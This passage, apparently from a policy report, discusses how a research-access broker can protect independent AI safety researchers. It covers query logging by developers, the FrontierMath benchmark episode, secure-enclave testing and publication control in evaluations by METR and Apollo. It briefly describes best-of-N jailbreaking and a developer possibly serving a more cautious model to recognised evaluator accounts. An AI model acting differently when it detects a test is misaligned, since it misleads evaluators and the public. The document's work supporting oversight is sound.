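The auditor can also check whether the gap is larger for the developer with the most leverage. Suppose 40 of the 60 conduct proposals concerned the example broker's largest supplier of credits, and the broker accepted four of those (10%) and eight of the other 20 (40%). Fear of losing $4m in credits would explain this pattern better than a general dislike of conduct research would. But the confidence interval around that 30-point gap would run from roughly 7 to 53 points, so the auditor would need several years of decisions to measure it well.

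The result also depends on how proposals are classified. A study of whether a model matches its developer's published safety claims could count as behaviour or conduct. If ten accepted proposals moved from the behaviour group to the conduct group, the rates would become 57% and 31%, and the gap would shrink to about 25 points. Two people should classify the proposals separately, and the auditor should publish the result under each classification.

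A broker could approve conduct studies but give them half the credits they requested, or take twice as long to decide, so credits and decision times are worth comparing as well as acceptance.

### The proposals nobody sends

The docket includes only requests that researchers thought worth submitting. Suppose another 40 people wanted to study developers' conduct but gave up after reading the criteria or hearing about earlier refusals. Then only 12 of 100 interested researchers received access, or 12% instead of the recorded 20%.

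Deterrence can even make the broker look fairer. If only 20 conduct proposals arrive the next year and the broker accepts 12, the acceptance rate rises to 60% and the gap disappears, even though the broker is supporting no more of this research than before.

An auditor can only estimate how many proposals are missing. The broker's log of early enquiries would show how many people asked about a subject and never applied. The auditor could also survey researchers who have never used the broker about which projects they dropped and why. Comparing the docket with published research on open-weight models, which needs no developer's permission, would also help. If bias in hiring tools makes up a tenth of that research but hardly appears in the docket, the broker should find out why.

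Each comparison has weaknesses. People may blame the broker for projects they would have dropped anyway, and many studies of developers' conduct rely on interviews or public records rather than access to a model. A small number of proposals to study developers' conduct does not prove that the criteria are deterring researchers, but a drop right after the criteria change would be strong evidence that they are.

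### Refusals, review and a reserved share

Publishing refusals is the easiest remedy. Each entry should give the subject, the developer concerned and a reason from a short list, such as weak science, lack of capacity, safety hazard or a developer's refusal to provide access. Applicants should be able to keep their titles private, because a detailed entry could reveal their idea to a rival or warn a developer about a study. The example broker would have 104 refusals a year. At an hour each, the entries would take one person less than three weeks, so the broker could not reasonably argue, as Anthropic does, that it receives too many applications to explain each decision.

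Reviewers from outside the broker should score each proposal's scientific merit and record the score before staff have any discussion with the developer about it. If a strong proposal then fails because the developer won't grant access, the record will show it. Applicants should also be able to appeal to different reviewers by a fixed deadline. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended independent reviewers, published criteria and guaranteed response times for appeals against account suspensions, and the same rules would suit rejected proposals.

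Neither remedy helps much if the broker keeps finding plausible reasons to reject proposals on the same subject. In that case, the broker could reserve a share of its places for questions developers are likely to dislike. Conduct studies made up 30% of the example broker's applications, so reserving 30% of its 96 places for them would give them 29 places instead of 12. In the hypothetical scoring above, 30 conduct proposals were strong, so the broker could fill those places without lowering its standards.

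Staff might treat a reserved share as a ceiling, or fill it with harmless projects labelled as criticism. People outside the broker's staff should decide what qualifies, and the broker should publish the number of unfilled places. It also needs to reserve some cash, because a place is of little use if a developer refuses to provide the documents. If the broker set aside $300,000 of its $6m, each of the 29 projects would have about $10,000 for interviews, public records or queries at list price.

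### Research without approval

The eligibility criteria matter less when researchers can work without a broker or permission from the developer. Anyone in a supported country can buy queries to a model, but the developer's terms still apply, and the legal position is uncertain.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to use a database doesn't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using it for an improper purpose. In an earlier case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, a court ruled that researchers did not violate the Act by creating fake accounts to test algorithms for discrimination. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute security researchers acting in good faith, but companies can still sue them.

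Harrington and Vermeulen concluded in 2024 that using an ordinary account to provoke forbidden output was arguably only a breach of contract, but that the law remained unclear in the United States and the EU. Copyright and data protection rules added risks, for instance if a test made a model reveal personal information from its training data. Of the six developers they studied, only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly promised legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for good-faith security research. They could not tell whether any developer's promise extended to safety research.

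A broker could negotiate a safe harbour for anyone who registers a research plan with it, including people it has not given credits. Longpre and colleagues suggested registering plans in advance so that developers could check flagged accounts against them. If the broker kept the register, a developer would need to ask only about the accounts it had flagged and would not see every plan.

Developers have suspended their usual enforcement before. For a public testing event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models through special APIs that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts. The organisers used secure laptops and a procedure for reporting vulnerabilities.

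Researchers can also get usage data directly from users. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, proposed that companies let people donate their chat histories. It also asked lawmakers to protect researchers who build tools to collect this data with users' consent but without the company's approval. Volunteers may differ from other users and are unlikely to donate embarrassing or malicious conversations. But the broker could pay for such a tool with its own cash, and no developer would have to approve the research question.

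## Check what developers can see of researchers' queries

Researchers whose projects a broker has accepted usually work through hosted access, so a developer may be able to follow their work as it happens even if it has no say over the broker's decisions. The contract between broker and developer should therefore state what the developer stores and which of its employees may read it.

### What one study reveals

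Suppose a researcher sends a model 500 invented conversations to test whether it discourages lonely users from seeing their friends. The developer can learn something at each step.

| Step | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|
| Account | Who holds the account and, if each researcher has a separate key, who sent the query |
| Prompt | The invented conversation, which gives away the question |
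| Output | Whether the model gave the bad advice, perhaps before the researcher has counted the results |
| Abuse monitoring | How automated classifiers labelled the exchange |
| Retention | All 500 conversations together, which show the study's design |
| Staff review | What a person makes of the study's purpose |

OpenAI lets approved customers keep prompts and answers out of its monitoring logs, but it treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as a separate category, so it would still know who was sending queries, when and how many. It also stores uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them.

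### How long developers keep queries

The terms below applied in November 2026, except those for the Gemini API, which date from February. They come from OpenAI's guide to customer data, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* and separate rules for its cloud service.

| Service | Ordinary queries | Queries flagged as possible misuse | Ways to avoid storage |
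|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | OpenAI's approval, for some features only |
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, and the classifiers' scores up to 7 | An agreement with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation | A temporary exception for some customers, on Fable only |
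| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | Authorised staff may read them | None mentioned |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No logging for abuse monitoring | Up to 90 days | A negotiated master agreement |

For safety researchers, the column on flagged queries matters most. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives "best-of-N jailbreaking" as an example of what the company wants to catch. Safety researchers also use this technique, which means sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. The people most likely to find an embarrassing weakness are therefore also the most likely to have their queries kept longer and read by staff.

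By default, Anthropic employees cannot read the conversations the company retains from these models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, the automated systems flag it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible customers can ask for logs of access to their own data. A broker should ask for these logs, because otherwise it has to take the developer's word that nobody read its researchers' queries.

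Buying a model through a cloud provider doesn't hide the queries. Google Cloud logs every prompt and answer for the most capable OpenAI and Anthropic models for up to 30 days, unless the model's developer has approved an exemption. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 there, customers must also agree to share the data with Anthropic.

All three companies promise not to train their models on paying customers' queries without permission. But Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow the company to use content from unpaid services to improve its products, and human reviewers may read that content. A broker that hands out donated credits should get written confirmation that the credits count as paid use.

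Even if a developer's promise not to train on researchers' prompts covers the broker, an employee who reviewed a flagged study could write new examples of the same weakness and train the model on those.

### Which harms have happened

| Possible harm | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Suspended accounts | Documented by Longpre and colleagues |
| Self-censorship | Researchers report that legal and account risks put people off, but the effect of logging alone is unmeasured |
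| Training on test questions | Test questions have ended up in training data, but no public evidence shows that API logs were the route |
| Advance notice of findings | Conjectured; a developer could get it from flagged queries |
| Special treatment of known test accounts | Conjectured, though developers have an incentive |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, describes training data contamination across widely used tests. But models learn from much of the public internet, where many test questions are available, so contamination does not prove that anyone misused query logs.

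Special treatment would be harder to notice. A developer that recognised an evaluator's account could give it a more cautious version of the model than ordinary customers get. Volkswagen did something similar with cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

A broker can check whether a model behaves differently for it than for ordinary customers by sending the same harmless prompts from its own account and from accounts bought by other people. If the model misbehaved 10% of the time for ordinary customers and 5% for the broker, about 430 queries from each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. At 2,000 tokens a query and $10 per million tokens, the check would cost less than $20. Both sets of prompts have to run at the same time on the same named version of the model, because developers update their models. A developer could spot identical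 prompts arriving from several accounts, so the broker should vary the wording and repeat the check without warning.

### The FrontierMath case

In the best-known case of a developer seeing test questions that outsiders thought were secret, the developer got access through a contract rather than query logs. The case involved FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of very difficult mathematical problems. Epoch AI released it in November 2024, and more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not publish the problems, and at least one news report said this would stop AI companies from training on them.

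On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had achieved a record score on FrontierMath. Epoch revealed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). In January, a contractor using the name Meemi objected in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's support.

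Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch had approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned them and could see the statements and solutions, apart from a held-out set of 50. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and told contributors that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, according to Fortune (2025). But Epoch later acknowledged that the contract would have let it tell them an AI company was paying, without naming the company.

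Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One reply to the LessWrong post advised Epoch to "get that agreement in writing".

The held-out set was a weaker safeguard than it first sounded. Besiroglu had described it as already in place, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said his team was still developing it and could not vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model on those problems. The economist Paul Romer wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI owned the statements of all the problems, including the held-out ones. A company that has the statements can work out the answers or practise on similar problems.

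The critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". OpenAI staff replied that they had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, and Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The documented failure is that contributors and readers did not know about OpenAI's access, so they could not take it into account.

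Even a finished held-out set would have caught only cheating that raised scores substantially. Suppose a model solved 25% of the 250 problems OpenAI could see and 15% of the 50 it could not. The standard error of that 10-point gap is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 50), or about 5.7 points, so the 95% interval would run from roughly −1 to 21 points, and an evaluator could not rule out chance. To do so, the evaluator would need a held-out set several times larger or a much wider gap.

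Epoch promised to tell future contributors more clearly who was paying and who could see their work. In 2026 it audited the benchmark and corrected errors in 42% of the problems, which raised models' scores but left their ranking much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Secrecy probably helped those errors go unnoticed, since mathematicians outside the project could not check unpublished problems.

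A broker should start by refusing any agreement that stops it from naming a funder or saying who can see a test. It should tell contributors both facts before they start work. Any promise not to train on test material should be in writing and cover material derived from it.

### Why both sides need secrets

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that discussions of access have focused on protecting developers and mostly overlooked evaluators. They define a privacy problem as an overlap between what the developer wants to keep private and what the evaluator needs from the developer (P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual if what the evaluator wants to keep private also overlaps with what the developer needs (P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅).

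| | Wants to keep private | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, design, training methods and data, details of safeguards | Assurance that nobody is misusing the model |
| Evaluator | Test questions, methods and scoring | The exact model version, sometimes without safeguards; probabilities, internals and data |

Abuse monitoring creates the second overlap because the developer looks for misuse in the same prompts that the evaluator wants to hide.

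Developers' ability to see queries already limits which tests evaluators run. ARC-AGI's organisers tested o3, one of the most important models to evaluate, on a "semi-private" set of their abstract puzzles. They held back the fully private set, which is the most trustworthy test. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to the risk of exposing questions through an API that the developer runs.

Bucknall and colleagues count an assurance as a kind of information, which suggests that evaluators and developers could get the assurances they need without seeing each other's confidential details. An evaluator that needs to know whether two tests used the same model could rely on an arbitrary version number that reveals nothing about the model's design. Similarly, a developer worried about misuse may need only a reliable warning, not the prompts themselves.

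A broker can require immediate reports of serious hazards and send the developer everything else when the study ends. Immediate reports address the legitimate concern that keeping queries secret could leave users exposed to faults the developer would otherwise fix sooner. For most other findings, seeing the queries early would let the developer correct the tested prompts, leave the underlying weakness in place and make the published result look out of date.

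### What each technical remedy hides

| Remedy | What it hides | What the developer can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Prompts and answers, once the request is over | The account, the timing, the volume, and whatever automated filters detect during the request |
| Shared broker account | The researcher's name | The content of every query |
| Confidential computing | Content from the staff who run the servers | Any signal that the approved software sends out |
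| Joint test in a secure enclave | The test questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator | The agreed results and usually the scoring method |
| Secret test set | The questions, until their first use | Every question sent through hosted access |

Under zero data retention, the developer promises not to store content after it returns an answer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. Customers of Google's cloud service must take separate steps in several areas to get zero retention, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

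The protection also excludes some of the tools researchers use most. OpenAI does not offer it for fine-tuning or for batch processing, which handles thousands of prompts in one job. A researcher could keep the protection by sending the prompts one at a time, but that usually costs more, so their credits would run out sooner. Outsiders also can't verify that a company has deleted anything.

Confidential computing replaces part of that trust with a technical check. The processor handles data inside a secure enclave, an isolated area that the machine's owner normally cannot look into. Before sending a query, the user's computer can ask for remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying the software running in the enclave. If the software differs from the version the user has approved, the computer does not send the query.

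The same hardware could run a test to which both sides bring secrets:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the test, and each inspects it.
2. Each checks by attestation that the enclave is running that program.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the model on the questions and releases only the score.

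Both have to trust the chip's maker, and flaws in earlier enclaves have let attackers extract secrets. The evaluator also needs proof that the weights belong to the model on sale. A single score suits a test with fixed answers, but a researcher exploring strange behaviour needs to read the outputs and change the questions. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who builds such systems, treats software updates, incidents and appeals as unsolved problems. A joint test with a frontier developer would therefore be closer to research than to routine purchasing.

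A secret test set needs no special hardware, but each question stays secret only until it is used. An evaluator that has 300 questions and uses 50 per model can test six models. Replacing the questions takes expert time; FrontierMath, for example, has 60 authors. Sarma and colleagues recommend continually writing new tests and storing the held-out sets outside the developers' organizations, under strict access controls.

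An evaluator can also look for leaks by reusing old questions. It could write 200 questions, send a randomly chosen 100 through hosted access and keep the rest private. If the developer's next model does clearly better on the questions the evaluator sent, general progress can't explain the difference, because the choice was random. With 100 questions in each group, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

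### One account for 96 projects

Suppose the example broker's 96 accepted projects share one account. A developer that knows only that a query came from the broker has a 1 in 96 chance of guessing the researcher. But if only two of the projects study how chatbots affect lonely users, anyone who reads a prompt about loneliness can narrow the author down to two people.

The timing of queries can then distinguish between the two remaining candidates. If one works in Dublin and the other in Melbourne, and the queries stop whenever it is night in Melbourne, the Melbourne researcher probably wrote them. If the broker has already published a list of its grants, the developer can look up the name. Each developer also sees only the projects that use its own models. If the largest supplier's share of projects matches its share of the credits, it would start with 64 candidates instead of 96.

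The broker can make it harder for developers to link queries to researchers by withholding researchers' names until their projects end and by sending everyone's queries from a queue at fixed hours. It could also invent decoy projects. Eight decoys would turn a group of two projects into a group of ten. If they used as many credits as real projects, which average $62,500 each, they would cost $500,000, a twelfth of the broker's credits. Few developers would be happy to donate credits for that, and most topics don't need decoys.

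Hiding the author still leaves the finding exposed, because the developer can patch the model without knowing who asked.

With a shared account, one project's mistake can also cut off access for all the others. If each of the 96 projects had a 1% chance a year of triggering a suspension, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or about 62%. Giving each project its own key would limit a suspension to that project, but it would also let the developer see which queries belong to the same study. The broker could use separate keys for projects likely to set off the filters and the shared account for the rest. It should also get a written promise that, except in an emergency, the developer will contact it before suspending anyone.

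### The security case for keeping logs

Developers have good reasons to keep some record of queries. Besides repeated jailbreak attempts, Anthropic cites espionage and data extortion campaigns, which its classifiers can recognise only by comparing many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* likewise describes queries that look like ordinary research individually but like a cyberattack together. Hurel and colleagues list access that continues after a project no longer needs it as a risk of outside access, and usage records are the simplest way to notice this.

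The record has to exist for a while, but the developer doesn't have to hold it. Large companies with strict confidentiality duties have already obtained this arrangement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the alternative to storage that OpenAI previewed in August 2026 with the 30-day retention rule Anthropic had imposed on business customers. Anthropic soon announced its own alternative.

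| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where content stays | On the customer's systems, or at OpenAI under the customer's keys | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who looks for misuse | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| Who receives the full alert | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer's staff see | The type and severity of the alert | No staff review required |

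OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describe the two designs. OpenAI was testing its design with early customers in August and offered it in its developer documentation by November. Anthropic developed its design with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. Neither announcement gives figures for how much misuse the systems catch or how often they flag innocent work, so a broker should ask for both figures.

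A broker could take the customer's place in either design, but it would have to check the terms. Anthropic's customers choose storage, encryption keys and fully automated review separately, so a broker that chose only the storage option would not be fully protected. Anthropic says that, until the new system arrives, some customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for "their own internal business applications". A broker that gives outside researchers access may not qualify, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

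OpenAI can also act against an account based on an alert alone. The customer may share content to appeal, so a researcher might have to reveal a study to keep it going. The broker should negotiate an appeal process in which an independent reviewer reads the prompts and tells OpenAI only whether they fit an approved plan.

### When the broker should release its logs

If the broker holds the logs, its contract should list the occasions on which a developer may see them.

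| Event | What the broker releases | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | The key's identity and times of use, immediately | The member of staff on duty |
| Alert that matches an approved plan | Confirmation that it has approved the work | A trained reviewer |
| Signs of a real attempt to cause serious harm | The relevant prompts and the researcher's name | Two people who have never worked for that developer |
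| Legal order | What the law requires | The broker's lawyer |
| Appeal against a suspension | What the researcher agrees to share | The researcher |

The broker should tell the researcher about each release of their data to a developer unless the law forbids it or a warning would help an attacker. It should also publish the number of releases each year by developer and type.

The workload would be manageable. If the 96 projects sent a million prompts a month and the systems flagged 0.5% of them, reviewers would have 5,000 to read. At a minute each, that is about 83 hours a month, or half of one person's time, and would cost the example broker around $100,000 a year. Studies of safeguards would set off far more alerts than average, so the broker should budget for them separately.

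A developer might want the logs the broker holds, and staff who came from that developer could describe a study to a former colleague without copying a file. The broker should encrypt the logs, let only the reviewers on duty open them, and delete them after 30 days unless an investigation is open. It should also record every access in a log that staff cannot edit. A board member whom no developer nominated should compare that record with the list of alerts and ask why any file was opened without an alert.

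## Check who controls what is published

Even if nobody at a developer reads a researcher's queries, the developer may see the finished report before it is published and have a contractual right to remove parts of it. Anyone judging a broker should read the publication clause in each of its access agreements, starting with the definition of confidential information. If the definition includes everything the developer has not published, it covers almost everything a researcher can learn through special access.

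### From full approval to no control

| Term | What the developer can do | Where it has applied |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole text | Block the report or remove any part of it | METR's October 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report |
| Redaction of confidential material, undisclosed | Remove evidence without readers knowing | The summer 2026 pilot at OpenAI |
| The same redaction, with a right to disclose it | Remove evidence, but readers learn that something is missing | METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic |
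| Redaction within named categories | Remove only the kinds of information the contract lists | METR's embedded team at Anthropic |
| No control | Comment, like any other reader | Research on open-weight models |

An evaluator can have the right to disclose redactions whether the redaction clause is broad or narrow. This right burdens the developer very little, because the evaluator reveals only that something is missing and roughly what kind of information it was.

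An approval clause also stops a report when the developer doesn't reply, while a redaction clause with a deadline lets it come out. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with, but most of those firms have no role in informing the public.

A developer's veto over publication can affect a review even if the developer never uses it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but kept all their conclusions. Readers still can't tell whether Anthropic found nothing it wanted to remove or the reviewers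 avoided anything it might block, but the disclosure lets them take the veto into account.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control because they feared for their trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have softened.

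Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

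Reuters' sources were anonymous, and people close to a negotiation may want to influence it. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wants approval rights over newcomers. This matters to a broker because most of the example broker's 96 accepted projects would probably come from researchers the developer had never worked with. The broker should therefore ask for the same publication terms for everyone it admits, and offer its own screening and security rules as the reason to trust those researchers.

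Evaluators may also soften a report without redacting anything. After METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions.

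A list of redactions would not show these decisions. A broker could keep the draft each researcher sends to the developer and have an outside reviewer compare it with the published version. This would reveal changes made after the developer commented, but not criticism the researcher never wrote down.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI conceded

Under Anthropic's tiers, SecureBio needs permission to publish and METR does not. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrowly defined kinds of information, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce allow broader removals.

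| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can ask to remove | Customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but nothing merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | What kind of information they covered and whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
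| Further limits | None announced | Needs proof or OpenAI's confirmation for what employees say | No results on internal-only models |

METR's terms are the best of the three, but they may restrict more than they appear to. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* introduces the categories with "such as", so the contract may list others. Architecture can also matter to safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, an evaluator would want to tell the public. A broker should ask for a complete list of categories and an exception for facts needed to explain a serious risk.

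Transluce has editorial control over its report but cannot publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models. This restriction could hide the risks of internal use that worried Apollo. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep an unreleased product secret, but that reason mostly disappears when it releases the model, so a broker's contract should end the restriction at release.

### Apollo's rule on what employees say

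Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would need OpenAI to confirm the gap.

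The rule helps readers because one engineer can be mistaken, and it is easier to hold a company to a signed statement than to an employee's casual remark. But the rule works badly for things that leave no record, such as whether staff feel able to report a problem, because a company is unlikely to attest that its own employees are afraid. Disclosing a company's refusal to attest could also expose the engineer, since few of the employees approved to talk to Apollo may know about the monitoring system.

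### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information (CNBC, 2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed the two men's explanation and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

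Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who tells an evaluator too much may also break a rule on sensitive information. An investigator would need to know what OpenAI's rules said about evaluators, what the employees shared, and whether OpenAI had dismissed people for similar breaches that didn't involve evaluators. CNBC's report doesn't include this information.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators even if OpenAI was justified. A broker can reduce employees' fear of speaking by having each developer promise in its contract not to punish them for answering an approved researcher's questions in good faith. The contract should also state what employees may share.

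### METR's November report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR had interviewed staff and examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including training and computing records and the results of unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR estimated that AI use caused about 80% of the acceleration.

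Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages, and reported that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment "more than we consider ideal".

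Anthropic told METR it had aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, also called the information commercially sensitive. He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would give others a roadmap and worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right call and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

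McCandlish's safety argument is worth taking seriously, because a report that warns about the speed of AI development would undermine its warning if it taught every developer to work faster. But the same secrets were valuable to the company, which planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Both motives favour secrecy, so outsiders can't tell which one led to any particular cut.

One way to judge a redaction is to ask whether the missing passage would show how fast Anthropic is progressing or what methods it is using. Only the methods would help a rival much. Anthropic let METR publish its overall estimate of the speed, but METR said the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates. Removing those estimates would be harder to justify than removing the methods, unless the detail revealed which methods were working.

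Despite the redactions, METR reached conclusions that were unwelcome to Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic therefore controlled much of the evidence but not METR's conclusions, although readers who disagree with those conclusions have little evidence with which to dispute them.

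Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced the narrower redaction categories for METR's embedded team. They did not apply here because, McCandlish explained, this project was separate from that arrangement and had begun well before it. The embedded team's first reports will show whether the categories prevent cuts on this scale.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine how it monitored its AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The summary appeared on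 22 October.

Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed nothing, a product name or the most important paragraph. As far as anyone knows, METR's November report lost more evidence, but its readers know that the loss was large.

These terms also differ from the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters in October, when it said evaluators could disclose major redactions. The pilot may have been an exception, or OpenAI may have changed its practice since July. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, and the November agreements give Apollo and Transluce a right to discuss redactions. A broker should have that right written into its contract, because a developer can depart from a standard practice without breaking any promise.

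### Which conclusions readers can still check

A redacted report may contain some conclusions that outsiders can test and others that they must take on trust. METR's November report has both.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | The scores of released models, and Anthropic's own earlier estimate of 1.7 times | The scores of unreleased models, which raised the estimate to 1.9 |
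| Growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration | Rough outside estimates of the computing power used | Anthropic's own records |
| The use of AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | METR's reasons for giving staff surveys little weight | The internal evidence behind the figure |
| No clear bottleneck will slow progress in the next 12 months | METR's warning that its view changed during the work | The analysis of bottlenecks |

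The estimate of speed depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. He also points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. The conclusion of that analysis is therefore the hardest to check, and METR itself had little confidence in it.

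The discussion of staff surveys shows how seeing the evidence helps readers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Readers can judge that reasoning for themselves, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had removed the polls and METR had written only that it gave some survey data little weight.

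Anthropic has said it broadly agrees with the report, but this is weak confirmation because Anthropic, although it knows the missing evidence, is the company being assessed. Agreement from someone who had seen the full report and had no stake in Anthropic would count for more.

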